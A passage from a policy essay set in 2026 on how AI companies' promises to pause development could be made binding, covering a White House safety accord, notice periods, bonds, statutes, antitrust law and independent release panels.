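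### How far the White House accord goes

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence extends some of these checks to Anthropic's rivals SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI, which also signed it. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers. Each company should have internal controls on its models, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor or evaluator to assess them, and an independent board committee to oversee everyone else. The controls should cover what models can do and how well aligned they are, both during training and after release.

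The accord gave no dates, but the companies agreed on some with the White House's AI task force on 3 December. Stan (2026) lists them in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
| --- | --- |
| End of 2026 | Set up a team of its own staff to watch over the safety of its models |
| End of 2026 | Engage an auditor from outside the company |
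| End of 2026 | Publish a plan, with dates, for building technical safety controls |
| End of January 2027 | Adopt its own minimum standards for those controls |
| End of January 2027 | Try to have independent board members meet and check that it is complying |

These deadlines are for setting up the arrangements, and there is none for the auditors to finish their work. The last item is worded especially softly. Each company only "will aim to" have the committee meet, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The standards are internal, so a company could presumably meet the January deadline with weak ones.

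None of these commitments is a promise to pause. If an auditor finds that a company's controls don't work, then under the accord the company should fix them and the board committee should make sure it does, but the company doesn't have to stop training or using the model in the meantime. The accord also creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves.

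Basu reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Amodei's description fits the text better. A company that follows the accord will have staff whose job is to notice danger and a board committee that hears from them. The accord does not include a promise to pause, but a company that later made one could have these people judge whether its conditions had been met.

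### Stopping the company from rewriting the promise

A fair judge doesn't help if the company changes the rule first, as Anthropic did with its pledge to pause. Suppose three things each have a 70 percent chance: the judge recognises the trigger, the company has not changed the promise, and its leaders then obey it. The chance of a pause is 0.7³, or about 34 percent, and a perfect judge would raise it only to 49 percent.

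The mildest remedy is to require a company to give notice before loosening its promise. This works if the notice period is longer than its leaders can see ahead. If they can tell six months in advance that the condition for pausing is likely to be met, but must give a year's notice, the promise will still apply when the condition is met. A company could defeat this by routinely giving notice every year, so that it would never have to wait long to loosen the promise, but people would at least see it doing so. The notice period should apply only to loosening, since nobody needs protection from a stricter promise.

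A company can also require someone else's consent before it changes its promise. Anthropic, for example, could let its Long-Term Benefit Trust veto changes instead of only consulting the trustees. A veto is useful if the trustees know enough to use it and don't owe their positions to the people they might refuse.

#### Contracts and bonds

A court can enforce a promise made in a contract, but only if the other party wants it enforced. If a company promises a large customer that it will pause, and both later decide they would rather have the new model, they can agree to drop the clause. A charity or a government agency would be less likely to agree to drop it.

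Another difficulty is that American courts might not enforce a contract requiring a company to pay a charity billions for training a model too soon. Courts generally enforce an agreed payment for breach if it is a reasonable estimate of the harm to the other party, but not if it is a penalty meant to frighten someone into compliance. The charity would lose little or nothing from the breach, so a court might treat the payment as a penalty.

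With a bond, the company hands over money in advance, and an independent trustee gives it away if the company breaks its promise. Lawyers would have to design the bond so that a court didn't also treat it as a penalty. If a pause would cost the company $10 billion, and there is an even chance that anyone could prove a breach, the bond has to be larger than $20 billion to deter one. Anthropic raised $81 billion from its public offering, so a bond of that size is conceivable.

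Posting a bond also signals that a company intends to keep its promise. If the trigger has a 25 percent chance of firing, a company that plans to break its promise expects to lose 0.25 × 0.5 × $20 billion, or $2.5 billion. A company that plans to keep it expects to lose only what it could have earned with the money, plus a little for the risk that the trustee makes a mistake. Refusing to post even a small bond therefore gives outsiders a reason to doubt the company's promise.

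But bonds can't be made large enough to outweigh the strongest incentives to break a promise. According to Basu, Anthropic's leaked prospectus laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion. If a long pause cut such a company's value by 5 percent, the company would lose $100 billion, and the bond would have to be more than $200 billion.

#### Statute

A company can't rewrite a law by itself, and a law can also bind its rivals, which removes the main excuse for breaking a promise. California's SB-53 makes such promises partly binding. It requires large frontier developers to comply with the safety frameworks they publish, with fines of up to $1 million per violation, a small amount for companies of this size. But developers may change a framework if they publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days, so it is easier for them to withdraw a promise than to ignore it.

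In its *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic asks for federal duties that go further than California's and New York's, including regular risk reports and at least one independent evaluator for each frontier developer. The Decoder adds that the government would have the authority to block risky models. Amodei's November outline also includes speed limits to prevent AI from building its own successors without a human check.

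A much smaller law might also help by requiring a year's notice before any developer loosens a published promise to pause. Congress wouldn't have to decide when a pause is right, because the law would only hold each company to its own published conditions until the notice period ended.

A company can avoid any legal penalty for broken promises by promising nothing. Penalties therefore work best if the law also requires each developer to state the conditions under which it would stop.

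### Making a breach expensive

If a company breaks its word without touching the text, it may still lose staff, trust or money.

Researchers who joined because of a promise can resign when the company breaks it. OpenAI's two-week halt in August 2026 may have kept some staff from leaving. Karpf notes that rivals offer top engineers pay in the eight or nine figures, so these engineers can easily afford to leave. But many would go to a competitor, which might be no more careful. One resignation achieves little unless others follow. Staff could solve this by pledging in advance to leave together, and the company could strengthen their threat by letting anyone who resigned over a broken promise keep their unvested shares.

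This pressure will probably weaken as AI improves. Claude already writes most of Anthropic's code. A company loses much less when its researchers walk out if its models can do their work, and many pause triggers are meant to take effect at about the time models become that capable.

Reputation has a similar weakness. Suppose breaking a promise gains a company 6 units of benefit once but loses it 2 units a year in trust from customers, regulators and recruits. The company should keep its word if it expects the loss to last longer than three years. But if its leaders think superintelligence is a year away and will decide everything, they will count a loss of only 2. Anthropic's record public offering, nine months after it withdrew its promise, suggests the loss may not be large to begin with.

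Courts can make a company pay for harm it causes, whatever it promised, which gives it a reason to be careful as long as it can afford the damages. If a company worth $2 trillion causes $20 trillion of harm, it can pay at most a tenth of it, and nobody will collect anything if the catastrophe destroys the courts. Liability is therefore more useful for smaller incidents, such as an agent breaking into another company's computers. If companies had to pay heavily for those, they would have a reason to pause at these early warnings.

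A broken promise might also count as deceiving customers or investors. Karpf cites Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, who argues that the commission could be much more aggressive in enforcing rules against AI companies and holding them liable for harm. But proving deception would require evidence that the company misled people about its intentions, which is hard to show when the promise openly reserves the right to change. Anthropic has also warned investors in its prospectus that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", which would make it harder for them to argue later that the company had hidden the danger.

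### What the law allows companies to promise

Companies that all want to slow down can't simply agree to do so, because the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids American competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. An agreement to hold back better products looks a lot like one of these. Good intentions may not be a defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a professional society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding because, the society argued, price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court held that competitors can't justify an agreement by claiming that competition itself is harmful. An agreement on safety standards has a better chance than one that limits the pace of development, since a court can weigh its benefits for customers against its effect on competition.

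A company that pauses alone, or promises to pause if its own model fails a test, makes no agreement with rivals, so it doesn't run this antitrust risk. A public offer to pause if rivals do does the most to change their incentives, but it also carries the most legal risk. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission accused Valassis, which published newspaper coupons, of using a conference call with stock analysts to invite its only rival to end a price war. The commission could object even if the rival never agreed. A court might well treat safety differently from prices, but a company's lawyers would notice the similarity.

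Amodei acknowledges that some useful kinds of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. Congress could exempt agreements to pause from competition law, perhaps only when an independent evaluator has found a danger. Companies can also ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge a plan, though its answer doesn't stop private parties from suing. *Coordinated Pausing* proposes four versions of its scheme. In the first, each developer pauses voluntarily, and only public pressure holds it to the plan. That version probably carries the least legal risk, but it also gives a company the least reason to trust its rivals.

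Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a type of company with a stated public purpose in addition to profit. Delaware law requires its directors to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of other people the company affects, and that public purpose, so they can approve a pause that loses shareholders money. Directors of ordinary companies also have considerable freedom, but they would find it harder to defend a pause that was bad for shareholders even in the long run.

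This freedom protects directors who pause, but it doesn't require them to pause. Directors who carefully weighed the same interests and decided to continue would usually be just as safe from a lawsuit. Only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce the duty to balance those interests, so members of the public who relied on a promise can't. OpenAI accepted a tighter duty when it restructured in 2025 under terms agreed with the attorneys general of Delaware and California. On questions of safety and security, the directors of its business must consider only the company's mission. That removes one reason to break a promise, but the directors still decide what the mission requires.

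Directors also can't promise away all of their future judgement. Delaware courts have sometimes refused to enforce agreements that left a board unable to decide central questions for itself. A company that wanted to make a lasting promise might have to put it in its charter, which normally takes a shareholder vote to change. Shareholders could be reluctant to add it, but once it was there, the company's leaders couldn't quietly remove it.

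### Pauses that serve the pauser

Competitors may lawfully lobby together for a law that would slow them all down. This is the obvious way round competition law, but companies can use the same freedom to ask for rules that protect their position, which is why Sacks and others suspect regulatory capture.

Karpf believes that Amodei's concern is genuine, but he describes the proposals as a series that "all benefit Anthropic" and expects the company to revise them when they get in its way. He thinks Anthropic wants the government to make everyone run the tests that Anthropic already runs. Spending $100 million on such testing would take 0.1% of the revenue of a company that brings in $100 billion, but 10% of the revenue of one that brings in $1 billion.

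A speed limit on all developers can also favour the leader. Suppose a follower is six months behind, and a law makes every developer work at half speed. The follower now needs twelve months to reach the point where the leader is today. The gap in capability is the same, but the leader has twice as long to sell its product before the follower can match it.

Companies may also support a mild rule to prevent a harsh one. Berkowitz suggested that endorsing a slower pace might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on someone else's terms. Senator Bernie Sanders was pushing for a more extreme alternative at the time, which would force a pause and outlaw the most advanced AI.

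A lone pause is the hardest form of restraint to explain as regulatory capture, because rivals gain from it, so Sacks's dare has some force. But a company that paused purely to prove its motives could make the world less safe if its rivals were much more careless and none of them followed. A company can answer the charge of capture at less risk by backing rules that slow the leader most, such as a compulsory wait for models that advance the frontier, which companies further back would rarely face. It can also commit to supporting the same rule if it falls behind.

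Neither answer is conclusive. Companies in second place have selfish reasons to want the leader to wait, so their support for such a rule is weak evidence of how much they care about safety. A rule can also benefit both the public and the company that proposed it. Anyone who wants to know whether a pause would reduce the danger has to work that out separately from the motives of the people who asked for it.

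### Promises that nobody can undo

All these devices make it harder for a company to escape its promise, even if the promise turns out to be a mistake. In 2024, Anthropic relaxed its original trigger for models that could copy themselves. If a statute and a $20 billion bond had backed that trigger, the company might have had to pause over a danger that hardly anyone believed in. A rigid promise could also forbid the training needed to fix a flaw in a model that customers already use.

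So somebody has to be able to release the company from the rule, and it matters a lot who. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that the rule is wrong, and that enforcing a wrong rule does 10 units of harm, as does releasing the company from a right one. If the company decides, it will always drop a wrong rule, but it will also drop a right one half of the time. Alternatively, five outsiders could vote, each independently right 80 percent of the time.

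| Who can release the company | Chance of release if the rule is wrong | Chance of release if the rule is right | Expected harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The company | 100% | 50% | 4.0 |
| Nobody | 0% | 0% | 2.0 |
| All five outsiders, if unanimous | 33% | 0.03% | 1.3 |
| A majority of the five | 94% | 6% | 0.6 |

In this example, a promise that nobody can undo is better than one that the company can drop, but it does more than three times as much harm as one that a majority of outsiders can lift. Requiring all the outsiders to agree is also too strict, because one mistaken member can keep a bad rule in force.

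The majority vote does well only because the panel's members make different mistakes. If all five rely on the same evidence and always vote the same way, they are wrong 20 percent of the time, and the expected harm is 2.0, the same as if nobody could release the company from its promise. A developer setting up such a panel should therefore choose people with different employers, funders and methods, which is difficult in a field as small as AI safety.
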